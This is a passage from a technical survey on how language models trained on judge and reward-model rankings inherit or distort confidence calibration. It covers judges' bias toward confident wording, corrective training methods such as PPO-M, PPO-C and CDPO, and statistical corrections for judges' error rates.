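The difference in accuracy overstates the harm done by the calibration penalty, because CaOPD's student also learns from a teacher with extra information. Comparing RLCR with GRPO is fairer and shows a drop of 4 to 9 points. Damani and colleagues reported a drop of less than one point, and Wu and colleagues saw accuracy rise with the same reward. The effect seems to depend heavily on the task and the training set-up, and the larger drop comes from Zhang, Peng and colleagues' own runs of a competing method.

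### From self-distillation to rankings

A judge that only ranks answers gives the student no percentage to copy, but its certainty can still reach the student in other ways. If the judge is instructed to prefer the response whose stated confidence is closest to its own, and it is 99% sure the answer is tungsten, it will rank "tungsten, 90%" above "tungsten, 60%" regardless of how reliable the student is. If a stronger model writes or edits the preferred responses, its percentages enter the training data directly.

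Selection can have the same effect even when the judge makes no errors. Suppose a developer samples four answers to each question and discards the lists in which all four are wrong, because they contain no correct answer to promote. If the student has a 20% success rate and its attempts are independent, this removes 41% of the lists and leaves a set in which 34% of the answers are correct. A model trained on the remaining lists would treat the student as much more reliable than it is, as a teacher does when it sees only good solutions.

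The proof about sharper token probabilities depends on matching the teacher's probabilities, so it doesn't apply to DPO, which sharpens the student's choices for other reasons. CaOPD's fix should transfer to DPO more easily, because the judge can rank stated percentages by their distance from the student's measured success rate. Zhang, Peng and colleagues list an extension to DPO as future work, so nobody has yet shown that CaOPD's gains hold when training uses rankings.

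### Inherited miscalibration in ordinary distillation

Experiments with image classifiers show more directly that students can inherit miscalibration. In ordinary distillation, a small classifier (the student) learns to match the class probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) did this with four teachers on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. They also tested mixup, which trains the student on blends of two images. The table gives overconfidence gaps in percentage points, calculated from their results.

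| Teacher | Teacher's gap | Student's gap, ordinary distillation | Student's gap, with mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | −2.9 | −3.1 | −3.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | −0.3 | +3.5 | +1.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | +1.2 | +4.7 | +3.0 |
| ResNet152V2 | +6.2 | +6.0 | +4.8 |

The students' gaps rank in the same order as their teachers', and only ConvNeXt-Tiny, the one clearly underconfident teacher, produced underconfident students. Inheriting a teacher's confidence can still be an improvement, since the same small network trained without a teacher had a gap of 14 points, far larger than any distilled student's.

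A well-calibrated teacher can make a student overconfident if the teacher is more capable. When ConvNeXt-Large was the teacher, its confidence and accuracy were both about 92%. After ordinary distillation, the student's accuracy was 83% but its confidence was 86%, because it had learned some of the confidence that only the teacher's greater ability justified. A language model would become overconfident in much the same way if it learned to state a strong judge's confidence.

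The pattern was less regular on ImageNet, a larger and harder image dataset. The worst-calibrated teacher had an ECE of 0.152 and produced a student with an ECE of 0.194, worse than the 0.127 of a student trained without a teacher. The other three teachers had ECEs of 0.050, 0.063 and 0.080, and their students had ECEs of 0.046, 0.042 and 0.038, respectively, so the least calibrated of these three teachers produced the best-calibrated student. There were only four teachers per dataset, and the ImageNet results cover only mixup students, so the results support only a tendency for students to inherit their teacher's calibration.

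A teacher's calibration also affects how much the student learns about the task. In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) distilled each of 17 teachers into two small image classifiers. The teacher's calibration error accounted for 92% and 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy, while the teacher's accuracy accounted for only 68% and 56%. Softening the teachers' probabilities with temperature scaling raised student accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 points in every reported pair with the same type of architecture. These results measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the students' confidence also improved.

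A language model teacher's answers can also be less accurate than answers predicted from its hidden states. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, report that Qwen2.5 7B answered 45% of a set of algebra problems correctly, while a small network that took its hidden states as input reached 52%. If judges have the same weakness, some of their wrong verdicts come from how they convert internal information into an answer, and a developer with access to a judge's hidden states could avoid some of these errors.

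## When the judge rewards confident wording

A judge that can tell right answers from wrong ones may still rank them badly if it favors confident wording. Suppose the correct answer is tungsten. The judge can reasonably rank "It's certainly tungsten" above "It might be tungsten". But if it also ranks "It's certainly tantalum" above "It might be tantalum", it is rewarding confident wording whether or not the answer is right, and the ranking loss will train the student to sound certain even when it is wrong.

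### How a taste for wording becomes a rule

Take a group of student answers with success rate q, each in a confident version and a hedged one. Assume that the judge can't tell which answers in the group are right, and that without any bias it would pick the confident version with probability q. Its log-odds for the confident version would then be log[q/(1 − q)]. A taste for confident wording adds a constant b to the log-odds, so the confident version wins with probability

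σ(log[q/(1 − q)] + b).

This exceeds one half whenever q is above 1/(1 + e^b). With no bonus, the threshold is 0.5, as it was for an accurate judge. When b is 1, the threshold is 0.27, so training favours the confident version even for answers that are wrong 70% of the time. When b is 2, it falls to 0.12.

DPO magnifies the effect. With such a judge, it multiplies the student's initial odds of writing the confident version by

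[q/(1 − q)]^(1/β) × e^(b/β).

Suppose q is 0.4, β is 0.1 and the student starts with no preference. An unbiased judge would teach it to prefer the hedged version by 58 to 1, but a judge with a bonus of 1 would teach it to prefer the confident version by about 380 to 1.

The second factor, about 22,000 here, is the same for every group of answers, so the student learns it as a general rule. Because the bonus favours confident wording in every pair, the student can follow it by writing "certainly" everywhere. Correctness favours confident wording in some pairs and hedging in others, so the student can use that signal only if it can tell its good answers from its bad ones.

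The earlier example had three equal groups with success rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the student could state only 10% or 90%. Training with an accurate judge led to an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.17. With a bonus of 1, all three groups are above the threshold, so the student states 90% for everything. AUROC drops to 0.5 and ECE rises to 0.30.

Confident wording has less effect on a better-informed judge. If the judge assigns 95% probability to the correct verdict on each answer, a bonus of 1 for confident wording only moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.44. If it assigns just 70%, it picks the confident version of a wrong answer 54% of the time, so the confident version wins at every success rate.

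The bonus can also change which answer wins. Suppose the judge gives "tungsten" a 69% chance of beating "tantalum" when both are worded plainly, which is a log-odds of 0.8. If "tantalum" is worded confidently and "tungsten" is hedged, the log-odds fall to −0.2, and "tantalum", the wrong answer, wins 55% of the comparisons.

### The size of the bonus in LLM judges

The experiments in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* let us estimate b. The benchmark, EMBER, includes 823 instructions, each with one right and one wrong response. GPT-4o added common phrases of certainty or doubt to the responses without changing their content, and people checked the edits. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders.

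The table shows how often the judge chose the right response. The last column is half the difference between the log-odds of the two columns before it.

| Judge | Both plain | Only the wrong one hedged | Only the right one hedged | Estimated bonus for plain wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 94.1% | 46.8% | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 95.5% | 72.0% | 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 90.4% | 58.0% | 1.0 |
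| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 94.9% | 86.3% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 96.2% | 88.3% | 0.6 |

A bonus of 1 is therefore realistic for the weaker judges. The estimates are rough and probably too low for close comparisons, because wording can't change the result of a pair with an obvious winner.

The judges penalised doubt more than they rewarded certainty. GPT-4o even penalised certainty slightly, as its accuracy fell to 90.9% when only the right response contained a phrase such as "very confidently".

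Hedging also affected judges in a second task, where they compared a single response with a reference answer. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's right answers when they were plain and 47.8% when they were hedged. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 92.7% to 73.7%. Human judges who did the same task on 100 answers were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones.

The last experiment produced rankings like those a developer might collect. Llama 3 70B compared responses from GPT-4o with responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the comparisons when both responses were plain. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses alone, it won 22.8%, a drop of about 1.6 in log-odds. A student trained on the second set of rankings would learn to avoid hedging and to write more like the weaker model.

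### Bias in human preference data

Judges may acquire this preference from their training data. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, counted hedges and emphatic phrases in four datasets of preferred and rejected texts. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, and emphatic phrases in 2.72% and 2.95%. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. As in EMBER, plain texts were preferred most, then emphatic ones, then hedged ones.

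The preference in the data is small, but a reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger one. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by the start of a reply, such as "I think it's". Its average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. If these scores work like the rewards in the Bradley-Terry model, a plain opening would beat a hedged one more than 99% of the time. The openings contained no answer, so the gap may be smaller for complete responses.

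Models trained on such preferences also shifted toward confident wording. Base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used hedges more often than emphatic phrases, while the versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback used emphatic phrases more often.

### Reward models and stated scores

When a student states its confidence, the main concern is percentages rather than phrases such as "I think". *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models also favour high numbers. It used RewardBench, a set of prompts that each have a better and a worse response, and appended random confidence scores, with high scores between 7 and 10 and low scores between 0 and 3. The table summarises the four tests on ArmoRM, a reward model, and Tulu 2 DPO 7B, a DPO-trained model whose implied rewards can rank responses.

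| What the model compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Better and worse response, no scores | Usually preferred the better response |
| Better response with a low score, worse response with a high score | Preferred the worse response much more often |
| Better response with a high score and with a low score | Preferred the high score |
| Worse response with a high score and with a low score | Preferred the high score |

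The last two tests compare identical answers, so only the score can explain the judge's preference. A judge can reasonably prefer a high score on a good response, but the fault that matters for calibration is preferring one on a bad response.

Leng and colleagues also compared Llama 3 8B and Tulu 2 7B before and after preference training. Llama was trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model's scores, and Tulu with DPO. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, both models gave a range of confidence scores before training, but afterwards their scores clustered near the top of the scale.

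A model can become more confident without becoming worse calibrated. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B with ordinary PPO and tested it on six datasets, with and without reasoning before the answer. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in nine of the 12 comparisons, often because accuracy had risen, although the researchers describe calibration as worse after PPO.

The damage is much clearer in a variant where a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, so that the biased reward model could reward the number. When this student answered directly, it stated almost complete certainty every time, so its accuracy and ECE added up to between 0.98 and 1.00 on every dataset. Its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52. The style calculation predicts these results when the bonus is large.

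### Repairs that retrain or replace the reward

Leng and colleagues propose two repairs for PPO. PPO-M retrains the reward model on the two responses in each preference pair, each with a high and a low confidence score. If R is the reward, the loss is

L = −log σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − log σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high)).

The first term trains the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on the better response, and the second trains it to do the reverse on the worse one. This requires no answer key. If a response is equally likely to be the better or the worse one, the two terms balance and the old bonus for high confidence disappears.

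But the better response in a pair isn't necessarily correct. If both responses are right, the loss still favours low confidence on the worse one, and if both are wrong, it favours high confidence on the better one. Every pair has one better and one worse response, so the loss contains no information about how often the student is right.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score. It removes the stated confidence c from the response, obtains a reward r̂ for the answer alone, and compares it with Δ, a running average of past rewards. The adjusted reward is

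r = r̂ + w(r̂ − Δ)(c − 0.5).

Leng and colleagues set w to 2, which simplifies the formula to

r = Δ + 2c(r̂ − Δ).

Confidence therefore works like a bet that the answer is better than average. At 0%, the student earns the average reward whatever it writes. At 100%, it earns or loses twice the difference between its answer's reward and the average. Because the formula is linear in c, the student does best by stating 100% confidence when its answer's expected reward is above average and 0% otherwise. This is another form of the 50% threshold, with the average reward as the cutoff instead of even odds.

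The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B when it answered directly. Each cell gives ECE followed by AUROC. "Visible scores" is the variant where the original reward model's input included the stated confidence.

| Dataset | PPO | PPO, visible scores | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.884 / 0.50 | 0.895 / 0.50 | 0.839 / 0.57 | 0.803 / 0.53 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.068 / 0.65 | 0.096 / 0.50 | 0.027 / 0.61 | 0.032 / 0.59 |
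| CommonsenseQA | 0.173 / 0.58 | 0.222 / 0.51 | 0.121 / 0.56 | 0.046 / 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.425 / 0.54 | 0.548 / 0.52 | 0.399 / 0.58 | 0.349 / 0.49 |
| Object counting | 0.508 / 0.50 | 0.497 / 0.50 | 0.479 / 0.52 | 0.441 / 0.53 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.408 / 0.49 | 0.495 / 0.50 | 0.385 / 0.49 | 0.332 / 0.53 |

Both repairs lowered ECE on all six datasets compared with ordinary PPO. The average fell from 0.41 to 0.37 with PPO-M and 0.33 with PPO-C. But average AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, barely changed, from 0.55 to 0.56 with PPO-M and 0.54 with PPO-C. On CommonsenseQA, PPO-C cut ECE by almost three quarters while AUROC stayed at 0.58. Most of the improvement therefore came from a shift to lower confidence.

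This is even clearer with Mistral 7B, the other student. On SciQ, PPO-M reduced its ECE from 0.097 to 0.011, which looks almost perfect, but its AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51, barely above chance. When the student reasoned first, PPO-M raised its SciQ AUROC from 0.58 to 0.66, and PPO-C raised it to 0.70.

### The DPO version

CDPO (calibrated DPO) applies the PPO-M idea to the student directly, so it is the closest of the three to the ranking losses in earlier sections. With r as DPO's implied reward, the loss for each pair is

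L = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)) − w log σ(r(better, high) − r(better, low)) − w log σ(r(worse, low) − r(worse, high)).

The first term is ordinary DPO, which preserves what the student has learned about good answers. The other two terms compare identical answers, so they train only the confidence score, as in LoVeC.

Leng and colleagues started from a Mistral 7B model already trained with DPO. They compared CDPO with further ordinary DPO on the same additional responses. These results are for answers with reasoning, and each cell again gives ECE followed by AUROC.

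| Dataset | Original DPO model | More ordinary DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.418 / 0.53 | 0.346 / 0.60 | 0.189 / 0.72 |
| SciQ | 0.094 / 0.58 | 0.021 / 0.67 | 0.055 / 0.76 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.185 / 0.61 | 0.092 / 0.66 | 0.068 / 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.325 / 0.63 | 0.217 / 0.62 | 0.176 / 0.69 |
| Object counting | 0.458 / 0.50 | 0.404 / 0.56 | 0.322 / 0.51 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.495 / 0.53 | 0.368 / 0.56 | 0.292 / 0.61 |

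Discrimination did improve here, with average AUROC rising from 0.56 to 0.66 and the largest gains on GSM8K and SciQ. The additional data account for almost half of that rise, since further ordinary DPO reached 0.61. On object counting, CDPO's confidence still hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

CDPO did not make the student less useful in conversation. Its score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical requests, rose from 13.4 to 15.9, compared with 14.3 after further training with ordinary DPO. Accuracy rose by 4.5 points on GSM8K and changed by about two points or less on the other five datasets.

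These results are encouraging for ranking losses, because CDPO used only the order of two responses and randomly chosen high and low scores. However, an ECE of 0.29 on professional knowledge is still poor, and the loss doesn't specify the right percentage.

### Whether newer judges have the same bias

Tests from 2025 and 2026 still find the bias, but it is much weaker in strong general-purpose judges than in the models EMBER tested. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, rewrote pairs of responses so that the worse one sounded more assertive and the better one less assertive, then measured how many of each judge's originally correct verdicts flipped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 5.9% of them, o4-mini 10.3%, DeepSeek-R1 11.6% and Qwen3 8B 17.7%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the EMBER judges, reversed 35.3%.

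Specialised judges varied more. Prometheus 7B, a model fine-tuned for judging, reversed 68.4%. Among reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama reversed 6.3% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 reversed 20.7%, although they were similarly accurate on the original pairs (86% and 84%). A developer can't infer a judge's resistance to confident wording from its ordinary accuracy. All these rates may be too low, because the researchers discarded any rewritten pair that made another judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, disagree with the human label.

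The most recent test, in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), used 500 pairs built from TruthfulQA, with assertive wording on the wrong answer and hedging on the right one. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. Yin and colleagues don't report accuracy on the same pairs without the added wording, so some of the errors may just be factual mistakes. But adding a warning about confident wording to the prompt cut the two weaker judges' error rates roughly in half, to about 4%, which suggests that the wording caused many of their errors.

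Other signs of authority misled these judges far more. When the wrong answers cited invented studies and institutions, Opus 4.6 was right 78.8% of the time and Gemma 4 only 51.0%. A student trained on such rankings could learn to sound reliable by inventing sources, even if the judge ignored words like "definitely".

Reward models still tend to favor confident wording. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. They argue that an ideal judge would rank answers as in the tungsten example, from a direct right answer down to a direct wrong one. Overall, all five models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, and hedging the right answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

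The bias also appears when judges score open-ended work. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models evaluated interview answers for hiring. Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61, and every model scored the hedged answers lower.

A biased judge doesn't always produce an overconfident student. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using the Skywork Llama model from the previous study as the reward model. The student's stated confidence didn't change. It rose only when they added a penalty for long responses, and accuracy on TriviaQA fell at the same time.

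Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to optimisation pressure moving from one flawed feature to another. A simpler mechanism may also contribute, since hedges add words and a length penalty lowers the reward for longer responses. The general-purpose training prompts probably also gave the reward model few stated confidences to score, whereas Leng and colleagues used a variant of PPO that made the confidence scores visible.

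### Judges that reward hedging

A judge can also have the opposite fault, a negative bonus for confident wording. With b at −1, the confident version wins only when the success rate is above 0.73. In the example with three groups, the student would then state 90% for the group at 0.9 and 10% for those at 0.6 and 0.3. Its AUROC would be 0.71, the same as with an unbiased judge. Its ECE would be 0.23 instead of 0.17, because it would be badly underconfident about answers that are right 60% of the time.

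In EMBER, GPT-4 Turbo slightly favoured hedged answers when it checked single answers from GPT-4 against a reference. It accepted 88.5% of the hedged right answers and 86.5% of the plain ones, and it rejected 88.5% of the hedged wrong answers and 91.7% of the plain ones. The same model favoured plain wording when it compared two responses, so the direction of the bias can depend on the task.

Trying to remove one bias can create the opposite one. Fein and colleagues found that some recent reward models, trained on data chosen to avoid a preference for long responses, penalise long correct ones. Similarly, a developer who instructs a judge to reward honesty about uncertainty could end up with one that favours caution too much. The preference pairs in LACIE also leaned towards caution, though its student models still learned to separate right answers from wrong ones.

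Whether overconfidence or underconfidence does more harm depends partly on how people react. In one experiment by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 25 people per condition played a trivia game with an AI assistant whose answers expressed certainty or doubt. When the assistant hedged some right answers early on, players made good decisions about whether to rely on it 66% of the time in those rounds and 98% of the time once its wording became reliable. When it was instead emphatic about some wrong answers early on, the figures were 76% and 86%. Underconfidence did more harm at first, but players recovered from it, while the effects of overconfidence lasted.

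### When plain wording is the better choice

A judge can reasonably prefer confident wording when an answer is almost certain to be right. "It's tungsten" is then more useful than "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it's tungsten", which is longer and may prompt the reader to check needlessly. The order Fein and colleagues propose also ranks a correct answer stated directly first. The preference becomes a fault when the judge also applies it to answers that are likely to be wrong.

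Human preference data can't show whether people reject hedged texts for their wording or for their answers, because the hedged answers may also be worse. When Zhou, Hwang and colleagues asked nine older models to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the emphatic answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. Tests with identical answers, such as those by Leng and colleagues, are therefore stronger evidence of bias.

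Plain wording also conveys confidence. Without seeing the answers, people in the same study relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" almost 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. Only about 10% relied on hedged openings. The researchers suggest that models should hedge without being asked and save plain statements for answers they are confident about. A judge could follow the same policy by preferring the plain version only where the student's success rate is high.

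This defence doesn't apply to percentages. "Tantalum, 40%" is as short and easy to read as "tantalum, 90%", so brevity and readability can't justify a judge's preference for the second.

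## Calibrating the judge and checking the trained student

A developer can catch many of these faults before they reach the student and detect most of the others afterwards. The simplest safeguards keep misleading confidence out of the training signal. PPO-C and PPO-M do this by hiding or counterbalancing the confidence line, and CaOPD does it by replacing the teacher's confidence with the student's own success rate. These safeguards don't help when the judge believes a wrong answer is right. To correct for that, the developer needs a sample of the student's answers with true labels.

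### Measuring the judge's error rates

The sample has to include many right answers and many wrong ones, because the judge errs at a different rate on each. Suppose people check 400 of the student's answers and find 200 right and 200 wrong. The judge accepts 190 of the right ones and 60 of the wrong ones, so h is 0.95 and f is 0.30, the same as for the lenient judge in the earlier example. The standard error of f is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or about 0.03, so the true rate could easily be from 24% to 36%.

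The apparent success rate was r = hq + f(1 − q). Solving for the true rate gives

q = (r − f) / (h − f).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, first used to correct disease rates estimated from imperfect screening tests. If the judge accepts 62.5% of a large group of answers, the corrected rate is 0.325 / 0.65 = 50%. Raising f by one standard error lowers the corrected rate to about 47%, and lowering f by the same amount raises it to about 52%.

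The other two rates are also estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* combines all three sources of error. If n is the number of answers the judge has marked, and people have labelled m₀ wrong answers and m₁ right ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − q)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + q² h(1 − h)/m₁] / (h − f)².

| Answers marked by the judge | Standard error of the corrected 50% |
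|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.11 |
| 5,000 | 0.030 |
| Unlimited | 0.028 |

Ten marks on a single question are therefore almost useless. If the judge accepts two of the ten, the formula even gives an impossible result of −15%. The correction works much better for large groups of similar answers. For those, the labelled sample soon becomes the main source of error, and more marks from the judge hardly help.

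The best mix of labels depends on the success rate. In a group where 10% of answers are right, nearly all the uncertainty comes from f. Labelling 380 wrong answers and 20 right ones, instead of 200 of each, would then reduce the standard error from 0.045 to 0.033. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests starting with a small pilot, for example ten answers of each kind, and using its results to decide how to split the remaining labels.

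### Putting the correction into the loss

The developer can train the student to copy a corrected group rate, or have the judge rank percentages by their distance from that rate. A loss like ConfTuner's uses one mark at a time, so each mark needs the correction. The developer can replace every acceptance with (1 − f)/(h − f) = 1.08 and every rejection with −f/(h − f) = −0.46.

These values are unusual for an outcome, but they average exactly 1 over right answers and 0 over wrong ones, so the expected squared error is again lowest at c = q. However, they are noisier. At a success rate of 50%, the variance of each mark rises from 0.25 to 0.55, so the student needs about twice as many marks for the same precision.

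The same replacement also fixes preference pairs weighted by their Brier difference. Suppose the student is right half the time and states either 50% or 60%. With the lenient judge's raw marks, the expected weight is 0.056 in favour of 60% and 0.041 in favour of 50%, so training favours the wrong number. With corrected marks, the expected weight is 0.066 in favour of 60% and 0.076 in favour of 50%, so training favours 50%. These results follow from the algebra, and none of the experiments described so far has tested them.

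### When the correction fails

The formula divides by h − f, known as Youden's J. In the example J is 0.65, so the correction enlarges errors in the measured acceptance rate by about half. J can be much lower. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges mark answers from two small models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. At 0.09, the correction multiplies errors by about 11. The confidence interval for that estimate included zero, so the judge may not have distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones at all.

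A judge's error rates can differ between models. Measuring them on one model and reusing them for another saves labels, but in Fiedler's case study this produced a confident estimate that ranked the less accurate model higher. In simulations where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one.

The judge's error rates need to be measured again on the trained student, because training favours answers that the judge accepts, which may include unusually convincing wrong answers. Suppose the student's true success rate stays at 50%, but the judge now accepts 45% of its wrong answers instead of 30%. The judge's overall acceptance rate rises to 70%, and correcting this with the old error rates gives an estimated success rate of 62%. The developer would see a gain of 12 points even though the true success rate had not changed.

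The judge's error rates can also differ between topics. In the earlier example of shared misconceptions, the judge accepted 68% of answers on popular history and 57% on chemistry, although 40% and 60% were correct. Correcting both figures with the overall error rates gives 58% and 42%, which still wrongly ranks history above chemistry. Using separate error rates for each topic recovers the true figures exactly, because these rates account for the judge accepting half of the wrong history answers and none of the wrong chemistry ones. But the developer has to suspect the difference in advance and pay for enough labels on each topic.

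PPI++, another estimator, is more reliable when the judge is poor. It takes the share of right answers in the labelled sample and adds λ times the difference between the judge's acceptance rate on the new answers and its rate on the sample, with λ chosen to keep the variance low. If the judge's marks carry no information, λ can fall to zero, so that the estimate uses only the human labels. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ remained reliable as J fell. However, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* finds that methods of this kind can be biased when the labelled sample and the new answers have different mixes of questions. The Rogan-Gladen formula avoids that bias if h and f are the same for both.

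### Turning preferences into probabilities

Error rates suit a judge that marks answers right or wrong, but when the judge compares two answers, its preference must be converted into a calibrated probability.

Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, calibrate their judges with a single number, β. Each judge graded two chatbot answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, seeing them in both orders, and the average difference in grades is the score s. The probability that the first answer is better is σ(βs), where β is chosen to fit human votes on the same kind of comparison. For Qwen3 32B, the best β was 0.50, so a two-point lead means a probability of 73%, rather than the 88% it would mean if β were 1. Fitting β lowered ECE from 0.14 to 0.03.

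They then used the probabilities, instead of wins and losses, to rate 55 chatbots on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Averaged over eight judges, the error against human ratings fell from 45.9 points to 17.9. The order of the chatbots hardly changed because it was already nearly right, but the original ratings had been too far apart.

Kargi and Salinas also use conformal prediction to give each new chatbot's rating an interval. They take 27 chatbots with known human ratings and divide the error in each one's estimated rating by its estimated standard error. For 90% coverage, they multiply the new chatbot's standard error by the 26th smallest of the 27 results to set the width of its interval. Depending on the judge, typical intervals were 74 to 143 points wide with calibrated probabilities, compared with 132 to 261 points without calibration. The coverage holds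 on average for chatbots that resemble the earlier ones, so it may not hold if the prompts or the kinds of model change.

Rescaling cannot remove a bias toward confident wording. When s is zero, σ(βs) is one half for every β, so any constant bonus for confident answers remains. A developer could instead fit σ(βs + bw), where w is 1 if the first answer is worded more confidently, −1 if the second is, and 0 if they are equally confident, and then drop the bw term when using the judge. The labels for this fit would have to come from checked facts, since human voters may share this bias.

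### Fine-tuning the judge on preference distributions

With more labels, a developer can train the judge itself to state probabilities. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of using 50,000 labels. In the first, they collected ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs of answers and trained the judge to imitate the share of votes each answer received. In the second, they collected one vote on each of 50,000 pairs and trained the judge by reinforcement learning with a Brier reward. The reward is 1 − (p − y)², where p is the probability the judge states for the second answer and y is 1 if the vote went to that answer and 0 otherwise.

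The table compares these with asking the untrained judge to reason and state a probability, and with temperature scaling of its token probabilities. The last column shows the share of pairs where the judge kept its verdict after the order of the answers was reversed.

| Judge | Method | Agreement with majority | ECE | Brier score | Same verdict after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Prompt only | 78.9% | 0.087 | 0.145 | 80.9% |
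| Gemma 2 9B | Temperature scaling | 80.7% | 0.083 | 0.122 | 79.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Imitation, ten votes per pair | 83.1% | 0.097 | 0.126 | 83.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Brier reward, one vote per pair | 87.1% | 0.088 | 0.095 | 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Prompt only | 72.4% | 0.169 | 0.197 | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Temperature scaling | 74.0% | 0.153 | 0.165 | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Imitation, ten votes per pair | 82.6% | 0.134 | 0.139 | 82.8% |
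| Qwen2.5 7B | Brier reward, one vote per pair | 85.8% | 0.102 | 0.110 | 90.1% |

One vote on each of many pairs worked better than ten votes on fewer pairs. The Brier reward made both judges more accurate and less sensitive to position, but it clearly improved calibration only for Qwen. Gemma's ECE was no better than with a prompt, and temperature scaling, which fits just one number, did slightly better.

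Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, cast the votes while playing randomly chosen personas, so the ECE figures measure agreement with that model. On a separate set with human labels, the Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward matched the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4, but that test did not measure calibration.

Even a judge that predicted human votes perfectly could mislead the student. If 80% of people prefer "tantalum, 90%" to "tantalum, 40%", a judge calibrated to their votes gives the first version an 80% chance of winning, and training will favour overconfidence. To train accurate confidence, the labels have to be based on which stated confidence better matches the facts.

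### Combining several judges

A developer may also have a panel of judges of uneven quality. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues for keeping nearly all of them and fitting a calibration curve to their combined verdict, whereas the usual approach is to keep only the most accurate. The developer first uses labelled comparisons to set each judge's weight, which is roughly the log-odds that its verdict is right. A judge that is right on 70 of 100 comparisons gets a weight of 0.83, one that is right on 50 gets zero, and one that is right on 30 gets −0.83, so its vote counts towards the opposite verdict. A three-parameter calibration curve then turns the weighted total into a probability.

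Li tested panels of 38 to 174 judges on four sets of answer pairs and scored them by negative log-likelihood, a proper scoring rule where lower is better. On RewardBench 2, the full panel scored 0.006 and the five most accurate judges scored 0.013. Most of the benefit appeared with about 30 labels. On RewardBench, the full panel reached 0.01 with 75 labels, while the top five needed more than 300.

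These numbers are hard to believe. On JudgeBench, the calibration curve raised accuracy from 74% to 99.9%, although it left the order of the scores almost unchanged. A curve that preserves order cannot normally separate right verdicts from wrong ones when their scores overlap. Most likely, almost every label had the same value, so the curve could reach high accuracy by always predicting that value with high confidence. To rule this out, a developer should randomise which answer comes first and make sure that the labels refer to positions, so that each position is correct about half the time.

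The theoretical argument is sounder, because a weak judge's verdicts can add information, and extra information cannot worsen the best possible Brier score if the developer knows exactly how the verdicts relate to the truth. But with few labels, the developer can only estimate the weights. Judges that share mistakes also add less information than the same number of independent judges, and adding up their weights makes the total overconfident.

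### Learning when to trust the judge

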